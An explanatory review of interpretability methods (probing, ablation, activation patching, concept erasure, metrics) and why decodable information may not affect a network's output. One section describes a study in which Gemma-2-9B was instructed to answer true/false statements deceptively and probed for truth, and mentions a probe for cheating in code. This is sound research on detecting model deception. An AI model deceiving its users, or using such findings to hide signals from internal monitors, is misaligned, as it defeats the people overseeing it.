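# Internal representations in neural networks that have no effect on the output

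## What it means to represent something without acting on it

Neural networks often carry information in their activations that has no effect on their output. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to find one digit of a number in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the network had to output the base-B digit of N that multiplies B^D. A simple regression recovered B^D perfectly from the network's activations (R² = 1.00), but every answer stayed the same when the researchers swapped in activations from a prompt with a different base.

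The swap covered one route through the network, the information that the answer positions take in from the position of the D token. The network did use that route, since 99.84% of the answers followed the other prompt when it had a different D instead of a different base. The route therefore carried the digit position and not the power of B, although a regression could find the power there. Darade and Thorat also searched the other routes and found that the network mostly kept N, B and D separate and combined them late, at the answer positions.

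Results like this are common in interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, and they are easy to overinterpret. If a researcher removes a concept and the output doesn't change, it may be that nothing in the network uses the concept. But a network can also use a concept heavily and still produce the same output without it. Explaining this requires knowing how a transformer builds its output.

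### How a transformer adds up its output

A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token's position. At the start this vector simply encodes the token. A series of layers then works on it, and each layer has two types of component: attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and an MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at its own position. None of these components replaces the vector. Each one computes an output and adds it to what is there already, so that after n components the vector is a plain sum:

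h = h₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here h₀ is the encoding of the token and each c is the output of one component. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out this decomposition and describes the running sum, called the residual stream, as the channel through which components exchange information.

A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers in the vector. Researchers say that a component writes to the stream when it adds its output, and that it reads a direction when its output depends on how far the stream extends in that direction. They often assume that a concept such as "plural" has its own direction, and that how far the stream extends along it gives the concept's strength on the current input. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that has not been rigorously proved, and a weaker version of it holds only for some concepts.

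Most current transformers also normalise the vector before each read, rescaling it to a standard size. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) leaves this step out of its analysis because it changes the magnitude of an update but not its direction. For any one input, normalisation acts roughly like a single scale factor. This approximation is good enough for following a concept through the network, but normalisation does make the same contribution count for less when the rest of the stream is large.

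After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the network turns these scores into probabilities. Researchers mostly work with the scores themselves, especially the logit difference, or margin, which is the score of the correct token minus that of a competing one. Because the output matrix only multiplies and adds, the margin is also a sum of contributions from each component (once the scale factor is fixed), and each contribution may be positive, negative or zero.

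### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier or regression, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations, like the regression in the digit experiment. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the concept is decodable at that place in the network. This does not show whether the network uses the concept, because activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later component uses.

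The logit lens needs no training. It applies the output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which gives the tokens the network would favour if it ended there. It only picks up information that is already in the format of the output stage, so it can miss a concept that a probe finds. Like a probe, it does not change the network's computation, so it can show correlation but not causation.

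To get causal evidence, researchers have to change the network's activations and observe the effect on its output. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and the choice affects the result. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of a network that continues "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". Researchers copy a component's activation on the plural prompt into the run on the singular prompt and check whether the preference moves from "is" towards "are". In steering, researchers add a concept's direction to the activations to test whether the output changes as expected. Ablation and steering can give different results, because adding more of a concept may change the output even when the output doesn't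 depend on the amount normally present.

The size of a component's effect depends on whether the rest of the network may respond to it. Its direct effect is what its output adds to the final scores if nothing downstream reacts, which researchers can calculate by multiplying that output by the output matrix. Its total effect is how much the network's output changes when a researcher changes the component and lets everything downstream react. Mueller and many other researchers call the effect measured by patching a component an "indirect effect", because they treat the input as the cause and the component as a step between the input and the output.

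### Four networks with the same null result

A toy example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose that component A writes +2 along a concept's direction when the concept is present in the input, and nothing otherwise. Ignoring normalisation, suppose also that each unit along the direction adds one unit to the margin if the output stage reads that direction. A probe placed right after A will detect the concept without error, but the effect on the margin depends on the rest of the network.

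In case (a), neither the output stage nor any later component reads the direction representing the concept, so the output doesn't depend on which components write to that direction or how much.

In case (b), a later component, B, cancels A's contribution. It reads the direction and writes −2, which brings the sum back to 0. If A writes nothing, B writes nothing either.

In case (c), the rest of the network outweighs A's contribution. A's +2 reaches the output in full, but the rest contributes −30. The margin is −28 with A and −30 without it, so the competing token wins either way.

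In case (d), B backs up A by writing +2 only when A writes nothing, so the output receives 2 whether or not A works.

The table gives the margin in each case, then A's direct and total effects on it. In case (a), B can be any other component that writes along the direction.

| Case | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Direct effect of A | Total effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
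| (a) Unread | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) Cancelled | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (c) Outweighed | −28 | −30 | no B | no B | 2 | 2 |
| (d) Backed up | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Removing A on its own changes nothing in (a), (b) and (d), so this experiment cannot distinguish them. A researcher who only counts correct answers would see no change in (c) either. But A is unused in only one of these networks, and in (d) it supplies the whole margin.

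The other columns do separate the cases. A's direct effect is zero only in (a). Removing B raises the margin in (b) but doesn't change it in (d), where removing both components lowers it. Steering also distinguishes (a), since adding +2 just before the output stage changes nothing there but raises the margin by 2 in the other three cases. The location matters because adding +2 before B in (b) would give B more to cancel. Real networks are more complicated than this toy example. A component may act entirely through later components, and so have no direct effect but a large total effect. The researcher also doesn't know in advance which of several hundred components is B.

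Philosophers of causation know these patterns well. Mueller illustrates (b) with their example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. He would also have survived if there had been no boulder, so his survival does not depend on the boulder, even though it depends on his ducking and his ducking depends on the boulder. In an example of (d), two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but if she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead. Billy's throw therefore makes a difference only when Suzy's is removed. Language models contain attention heads that likewise make a difference only when another component is removed, and the restoration of a lost effect by later components is called self-repair.

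The zero in (b) depends on B reading what A wrote. If B wrote −2 based on other inputs, removing A alone would move the margin to −2, removing B alone would move it to +2, and removing both would leave it at 0. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a pair like this, which can be removed together but not separately, to argue that parts should count as unimportant only if they can be removed in any combination without changing the output.

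Redundancy can also involve many units instead of one spare. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a network in which ablating a single unit that separates function words (such as "the" and "of") from content words changed next-token predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a unit of information. Removing the direction for that distinction from the whole layer's output hurt predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction. An experimenter who tested only single units would have missed that the network relies on this distinction.

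All four cases rest on the assumption that the researcher removed what they meant to remove, which is often false. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted the direction that a probe had found and then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case he checked, because the network had also stored the same quantity along other directions. An unchanged output after such a deletion is little evidence about whether the network needs the concept, because the concept is still there.

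### What an effect is relative to

"No effect" is short for "no effect on this measure, on these inputs, at this position". In case (c), for example, A has no effect on the answer but has an effect of 2 on the margin. Similarly, in a network with several output stages, a concept can affect one stage and not another. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports on a particle physics network with an output stage that estimates a direction. Concepts related to the quality of the recorded event were reliably decodable, but neither removing nor imposing them changed the direction estimate. They might still affect other estimates drawn from the same activations.

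In language models, the effect of such a representation on the output is often small but not zero. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared internal features that a probe relied on with features that mattered for the model's own true-or-false answers. Ablating features that ranked high on both counts flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. Whether 6% counts as "no effect" depends on what it is compared with. Counting flips also misses any shift in the scores that is too small to change an answer.

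Whether an experiment shows that a network uses a representation also depends on where researchers intervene. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small networks to close nested brackets and probed them for the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. The probe was weak, with a correlation of 0.35. Removing the two main directions it used from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy, and removing eight reduced it by 1.5 percentage points. But when the researchers removed the corresponding eight directions from the vectors that determine where attention heads attend, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses this information, which the residual-stream result alone would not have suggested.

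Whether A appears to matter depends on the inputs. In the toy example, if the rest of the network contributes −1 instead of −30, A's +2 decides the answer. A will look useless on a set of test prompts where the competing token always wins by a wide margin, and essential on a set where the margin is narrow. Narrow test sets also hide differences between components. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help predict country names. On a narrow set of texts, the two may have much the same effect, so removing either one changes little.

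Position is the easiest condition to forget. Most experiments on language models measure the effect on the next token, but attention also lets later positions use information from earlier ones. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, built a task in which the first half of each sequence is random and the second half consists of whichever tokens most often followed the token "A" in the first half. Whether the previous token was an "A" doesn't help predict the next token in the random half, but the second half depends on this information. Networks trained without any learning signal from later positions to earlier ones failed to learn the task. Someone who ablated the information about "A" in the first half and looked only at the next token would find no effect. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026),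 which measures how strongly internal structures can bring a concept to expression, extends its measure to later positions for the same reason.

### Represented and used information before interpretability

The word "represent" causes confusion because people use it for claims of very different strength. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control networks, describes a range from extracting a correlated signal to steering the network by editing that signal. Some definitions require that the network use what it represents. Barez and colleagues require a "feature" to be causally relevant as well as predictive, so a direction that the rest of the network doesn't read is not a feature by their definition. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, draw on a philosophical tradition in which an internal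 state gets its content from its causal role, which includes both its causes and its downstream effects. On that view, "represented but not used" is close to a contradiction. Because a probe shows only that information can be extracted, "decodable" is a safer description of its result than "represented".

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem with brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between information that researchers can decode from neural activity and information that downstream areas use. It cites 2018 work on human vision by Grootswagers and colleagues, who found that an object's category is decodable across broad parts of the visual system, but that only some of those representations predict how people categorise what they see.

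Animal experiments also taught neuroscientists early on that interventions can mislead. Briefly silencing a song region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, whereas birds with a permanent lesion in the same region recover, because the sudden silencing also upsets circuits downstream. In mice, Li and colleagues (2016) silenced an area that prepares movements. When they silenced it in one hemisphere, the preparatory activity returned soon after the silencing ended, but when they silenced it in both, the activity had still not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Silencing both hemispheres was necessary to show that each side could restore the other, much as in case (d).

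## Checking that the concept is represented, and removing it

Before asking why a concept has no effect, a researcher needs good evidence that the network represents it and that the experiment removed it. Both are harder to establish than they look, because a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the network, and an attempt to remove the concept can leave most of it in place.

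### Training a probe

To train a linear probe, researchers run the network on many labelled inputs, such as words tagged with their part of speech, and save the activation vector h at one layer. They then fit a matrix A and a vector b, without changing the network, so that the scores Ah + b are highest for the correct label. With two classes, such as singular and plural, they only need to find one direction w and a threshold, and the probe predicts "plural" when w·h is above the threshold. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on inputs it was not trained on.

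A probe's accuracy means little without knowing how accurate guessing would be. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained probes on BERT, an early transformer language model. Their probe for named entities (people, places and so on) was right 93.5% of the time, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1%. Their probe for coarse parts of speech scored 92.3%, compared with 31.8% for guessing.

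A high score from a linear probe shows that a linear function of the activations predicts the label on similar data. But the probe has its own parameters and training data, so if the activations preserve the identity of each word, the probe may memorise which label goes with which word.

### Checks on the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict these tags instead of the real ones. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The table gives their results, in percent, for probes on the first layer of the language model ELMo.

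| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the large MLP predicts meaningless tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

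However, the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, even though another test had suggested that it was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that random labels isolate the probe's contribution. The tags depend on word identity, which the network represents and which is easier to read from some layers than others. Low selectivity therefore means that memorisation could explain the result, but doesn't prove that it does.

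Random control labels must also let a probe use any shortcut that works with the real labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, beat the shuffled control.

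Training the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights tests whether the result depends on anything the network learned. A probe may still recover the concept from this copy, because random layers scramble their input but often preserve the information in it. Darade and Thorat made this comparison for their digit network. It matters even more with flexible methods, because even an intervention can give a meaningless positive result if the map behind it is powerful enough. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) fitted nonlinear maps between the internal states of language models and the steps of an algorithm, and tested them by swapping the mapped states between inputs. In models with random weights, which cannot do the task, the outputs still matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time.

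A regression on the raw inputs shows whether the concept is easy to predict without the network. Jiang probed small networks for the nesting depth of brackets, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A linear probe can read the depth from any layer that keeps these two counts, and in his transformer the probe already reached its best performance after the first layer. If a regression on such counts does as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence that the network computed anything more complex.

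Finally, the test set should contain words that were not in the probe's training data. Otherwise a probe for tense can memorize that "walked" is a past form without detecting anything that past-tense verbs have in common.

### Concepts that the training task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, held out words in this way and found that networks encode properties that don't help with their task. They trained pre-transformer sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these encoders still recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. The results for singular and plural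 subjects and objects were similar.

Much of this information came from the encoders' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to 61–64%, but remained about the same whether or not the training data varied in tense. They also trained a network to compare the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although the letter was noise for the task. Smaller networks encoded less of this noise.

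Each of these networks had one narrow task. A language model that predicts every kind of text has some use for tense, so the experiments don't show how often such models carry useless information.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues tested use directly, by removing the concept and measuring the effect on BERT's predictions. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept on the activations at one layer.
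2. Project out the direction w that it found, replacing h with h′ = h − (w·h)w, where w has length 1. Now w·h′ = 0, so this probe has nothing left to read. A concept with several classes has a direction for each.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and project out its direction too, repeating until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and measure how its predictions change.
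5. Do the same with an equal number of random directions, because deleting enough directions damages any network.

The first three steps make up an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The table shows the results at BERT's last layer, in percent. The intact network predicted words with about 94% accuracy.

| Concept | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the concept | Word prediction without random directions |
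|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy did not predict how much a concept mattered to the model's performance. The probe identified phrase boundaries more accurately than grammatical relations, but removing phrase boundaries did not hurt performance. Across the six concepts, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was about 0.09. Six concepts are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundary result shows that removing a concept from a given layer can be harmless even when a probe can detect it there.

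That null result also depended on the inputs. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which explains the 94%. When the researchers masked the word, the intact network scored 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases start lowered this to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from removing random directions.

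The large effects also need careful interpretation. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions for grammatical relations destroys almost everything, as the random control shows. Elazar and colleagues also supplied the correct labels to the damaged network and retrained its output stage. Word prediction recovered to 92.7% for fine parts of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the removal also erased other information.

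Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three concepts. INLP failed the random control for grammatical relations and fine parts of speech, because removing random directions harmed word prediction more than removing the concept's own directions. They also used two more precise methods, which removed 45 directions for fine parts of speech where INLP had removed 765. With LEACE, one of these methods, word prediction accuracy fell to 71.0%, while removing random directions left it at 94.0%. BERT does rely on parts of speech, but the effect is about 23 percentage points, compared with 82 in the original study. The researchers did not have the data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries.

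### Complete and selective removal

A removal should be complete, leaving none of the concept for the network to use, and selective, leaving other information intact. (Hewitt and Liang use "selective" in a different sense.) The output may stay the same after an incomplete removal because the network is still using the concept, and it may change after an unselective one because the network has lost other information.

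Incomplete removal can also produce a misleading drop in performance. In Jiang's example, a network writes the same binary value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe happens to use the first copy. Projecting out that copy leaves (0, y). If later components read the first copy, the network fails even though the concept is still represented. If they read the second, the output doesn't change, even though the network depends on the concept.

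Jiang's null results reversed when he replaced single-direction ablation with INLP. He had trained several small networks to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, or to track a sequence of permutations. Removing one direction reduced their accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing up to 100 directions eliminated 78 to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 4%. In one training run, however, the network still solved the task after he removed 23 directions, even though a fresh probe then scored 51.4%, where chance is 50%. That result is much better evidence that a representation is dispensable than an unchanged output after a single projection.

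Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, put numbers on both requirements. They train separate "validation" probes, which play no part in the removal, and apply them to the altered activations. For a concept with k possible values, the completeness of a removal is

c = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ

where δ is the distance between the validation probe's probabilities and an even split. If the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 when there are two options, δ is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2. Selectivity measures how little the validation probes for other concepts change, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

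Canby and colleagues tested several methods on BERT's final layer, using the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. INLP, which removes the distinction between singular and plural, scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A method that uses the same classifiers to swap singular for plural scored 1.00 and 0.72. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the altered activations correspond to no possible input. INLP's low completeness score may also partly reflect that the validation probes were not trained on such activations. Swapping avoids this problem because the subject still has a number. If a validation probe confirms that the value has changed and the output still doesn't change, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the concept than removal alone can provide.

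### Newer erasure methods

*LEACE* (2023) replaces INLP's repeated training with an exact solution. It proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. A linear probe's expected loss can't be lower than it would be if each activation were replaced by its class average. If these averages are all equal, the probe would then receive the same input for every class, so it couldn't do better than a constant guess. The method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

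Erasing a concept with two values requires removing at most one direction, after rescaling the data so that it varies equally in all directions. In Jiang's example, the class averages differ along (1, 1), and removing that direction eliminates both copies. The paper also introduces "concept scrubbing", which erases the concept at every layer. Erasing it at only one layer may not be enough. Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one layer of BERT and found that a probe could often recover them from later layers.

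LEACE's guarantee covers average loss for linear probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may still rank examples better than chance even when the class averages are equal. A more serious problem is that the network's own MLPs are nonlinear. For example, if singular nouns sit at 0 along some direction and plural nouns are split evenly between −1 and +1, both averages are 0 and LEACE would change nothing. But a component that responds to distance from 0 could separate singular from plural nouns perfectly.

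Some recent methods are also designed to block nonlinear probes. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) gradually remove nonlinear dependence on the concept and track how much other useful information is lost. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to encode an activation without the concept and another to rebuild the original from that code plus the concept's value. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is statistically independent of the concept, the erasure is complete and loses nothing else. Training only approximates these two conditions, and the proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation.

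For testing whether a network uses a concept, the method of Simai and colleagues is more naturally suited to changing the concept's value than to removing the concept. The original network's later layers cannot process the code that the method produces, but they can process an activation rebuilt with a different value of the concept.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

Probes can also mislead about which parts of an activation affect the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues analyzed a probe for whether a statement is true. They applied it to Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False". The probe's direction separated true from false statements almost perfectly, scoring 0.98, where 0.5 is chance.

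The researchers split the model's activations at layer 20 using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the margin between "True" and "False" was to a small change in each feature's strength.

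Only 12 of the 100 features that the probe weighted most heavily were also among the 100 that the answer was most sensitive to. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. This is far more than chance, which would give less than one shared feature in 100.

The flip rates given earlier came from subtracting groups of these features from the activation. Removing 16 shared features, meaning ones that ranked high on both lists, gave a flip rate of 13%, and removing 54 gave 27%, compared with about 6% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the order was the same but the gap was smaller, with 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

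Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so truth as the probe measures it did affect the output. Geometric alignment, which ignores how strongly a feature is active, failed to locate that effect. When the researchers also took activity into account, 16 features were enough to flip 17.6%. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows an extreme version of the problem in a toy network, where some autoencoder features matched a known concept's direction almost exactly but were never active when the concept was present, so ablating them did nothing.

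Ablating the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by only about a quarter. Most of the truth signal was still in the model, so the 6% also doesn't measure the effect of removing it. The shared features pushed the model towards saying "True", whether or not that was correct, and removing them did not make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

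These results come from one layer of one model, using one autoencoder and a task with a one-word answer. Features that don't affect the choice between "True" and "False" might still affect how the model explains its answer, or what it writes several sentences later. The coherence check was equally narrow, since it only required the output to be one of those two words. Tiwari and colleagues also tried the method on a probe for cheating in code, using Qwen3-8B, but the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Ablating the autoencoder's features barely changed the probe's reading of the original activations, because those features didn't capture most of what the probe detected.

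## Measuring how much a component affects the output

After finding a concept in a component's output, a researcher needs to measure how much that component affects the network's output. The result depends on whether later components are allowed to change in response, what replaces the component's output, and the scale used to measure the change. A poor choice of any of these can hide a real effect or create a false one.

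### Direct and total effects

Let r be the residual stream after the last layer, at the position where the network predicts the next token, and let c be one component's contribution to r. The network divides r by a scale factor S, which grows with the length of r, and then applies the output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix. This matrix has a row w for each token, so the score of token y is w_y · r / S, apart from constants. Since r is a sum, c's share of the score is easy to calculate:

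direct effect on y = (w_y · c) / S

The formula for the effect on the margin uses w_y − w_z instead of w_y, where z is the competing token. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) keeps S at its value from the intact run, so that the direct effects of all components add up to the score.

The total effect requires a second run:

total effect = m(x) − m(x | c ← c′)

Here m(x) is the margin on input x. The second term is the margin after the researcher replaces c with another value c′ and recomputes everything downstream.

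These two measures often disagree. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. Backup components and the scale factor can both cause such a gap. Suppose the correct token's score is 15 and dividing by the new, smaller S raises every contribution by 2%. The score after ablation is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 even if no other component reacts.

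McGrath and colleagues measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. For most layers and prompts, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. Neither measurement is enough alone, as the cancelled and backed-up networks in the toy example showed.

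### Choosing what replaces the component

The choice of c′ determines what the experiment measures. Zero ablation sets c′ to 0 to see how the network performs when the component adds nothing. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set, so that its output no longer varies between inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different, random input, which shows what happens when the component responds to the wrong input. Counterfactual ablation is a more controlled version that uses a matched input without the information of interest, such as the same sentence with different names.

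Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add another option, which is to search for the constant that changes the network's predictions least:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(x | c ← a), M(x) ) ]

M(x) is the network's prediction, L measures how far apart two predictions are, and E is the average over inputs. This shows how well the network could do if the component gave it no information about the current input.

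Li and Janson point out that a replacement can do harm both by deleting information and by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a component writes 10 for singular nouns and 12 for plural ones. Resample ablation will sometimes write 10 for a plural noun, which falsely signals a singular noun to later components. Zero ablation writes 0, which later components never received in training, so their response may be arbitrary. Even mean ablation writes 11, which matches neither kind of noun.

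Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information, because each replaces the component's value with one that doesn't depend on the current input. The expected damage from a random replacement averages the damage from different constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. Any damage beyond what optimal ablation causes must therefore come from spoofing.

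Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, using a task called indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, Mary and John visit a shop and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the correct next word is "Mary". The table shows the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method, for the median component. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of components agreed with the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

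| Ablation | Optimal damage as share of this method's damage | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounted for about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) likewise reports that zero ablation was too aggressive, and that a reduced network had to keep more components to still perform well. A large effect under zero ablation is therefore weak evidence that the network needs the component's information. But if zero ablation leaves the predictions unchanged, optimal ablation can't do more damage on the same measure.

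There are exceptions when the measure is a single score. When Rushing and Nanda zero-ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small model, the correct token's score sometimes rose even though the head had been supporting that token. This happened because removing the head shrank S, which amplified everything else.

Mean ablation can hide an effect in another way. If every noun in the reference set is plural, the average output is 12, the same as the output it replaces, so the ablation changes nothing. The reference set has to include inputs with different values of the concept. Resample ablation avoids this problem if the other inputs vary, but its results are noisy. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts and still saw large differences between individual replacements.

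### Activation patching and the restoration score

Activation patching usually starts from a clean prompt and a corrupted one that has a different answer. The restoration score is the share of the difference in margin that a component's clean activation restores in the corrupted run:

restoration = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

For example, if the margin is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted one and −2.8 after patching, patching the component restores 0.7 / 7 = 0.1 of the difference. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means full restoration, though the score can fall outside this range. It becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted margins are close.

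The score also depends on how the researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared swapping a name with adding random noise to its encoding. When they restored a group of heads whose output indicates which name not to repeat, the restoration score was 1.04 after the swap but 0.49 after the noise. The noise also disrupted the "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output. These heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, but under noise they put 0.26 on it and 0.21 on the other name.

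Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run, and noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that each method can miss a component that the other finds. If a later component needs signals from both A and B, denoising A alone does nothing, because B's signal is still corrupted. If either signal is enough, noising A alone does nothing, because B's signal is still intact. Evidence that a component has no effect should therefore include both denoising and noising.

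Patching also reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can locate components that distinguish the two people, but not those that detect that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for one. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, changing the second mention of the repeated name exposed only one of the three name movers, but changing the two names at the start of the sentence exposed all three with almost every method.

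### Choosing a metric

Researchers usually report the change in the margin, the correct token's probability, accuracy, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after the intervention:

KL = Σ p_before(t) · ln( p_before(t) / p_after(t) )

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. The next table shows the effect of an ablation that lowers the margin by 2, in a simplified case with only two tokens.

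| Margin | Probability of correct token | KL (nats) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 → 6 | 99.97% → 99.75% | 0.001 | Stays right |
| 2.5 → 0.5 | 92.4% → 62.2% | 0.243 | Stays right |
| 1 → −1 | 73.1% → 26.9% | 0.462 | Becomes wrong |
| −4 → −6 | 1.8% → 0.2% | 0.020 | Stays wrong |

The component contributes the same amount to the margin in every row, but accuracy changes only in the third, even though in the second the probability falls by 30 percentage points and KL is well above zero. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the margin because each component adds to it directly, whereas a component's effect on probability depends on what the other components contribute.

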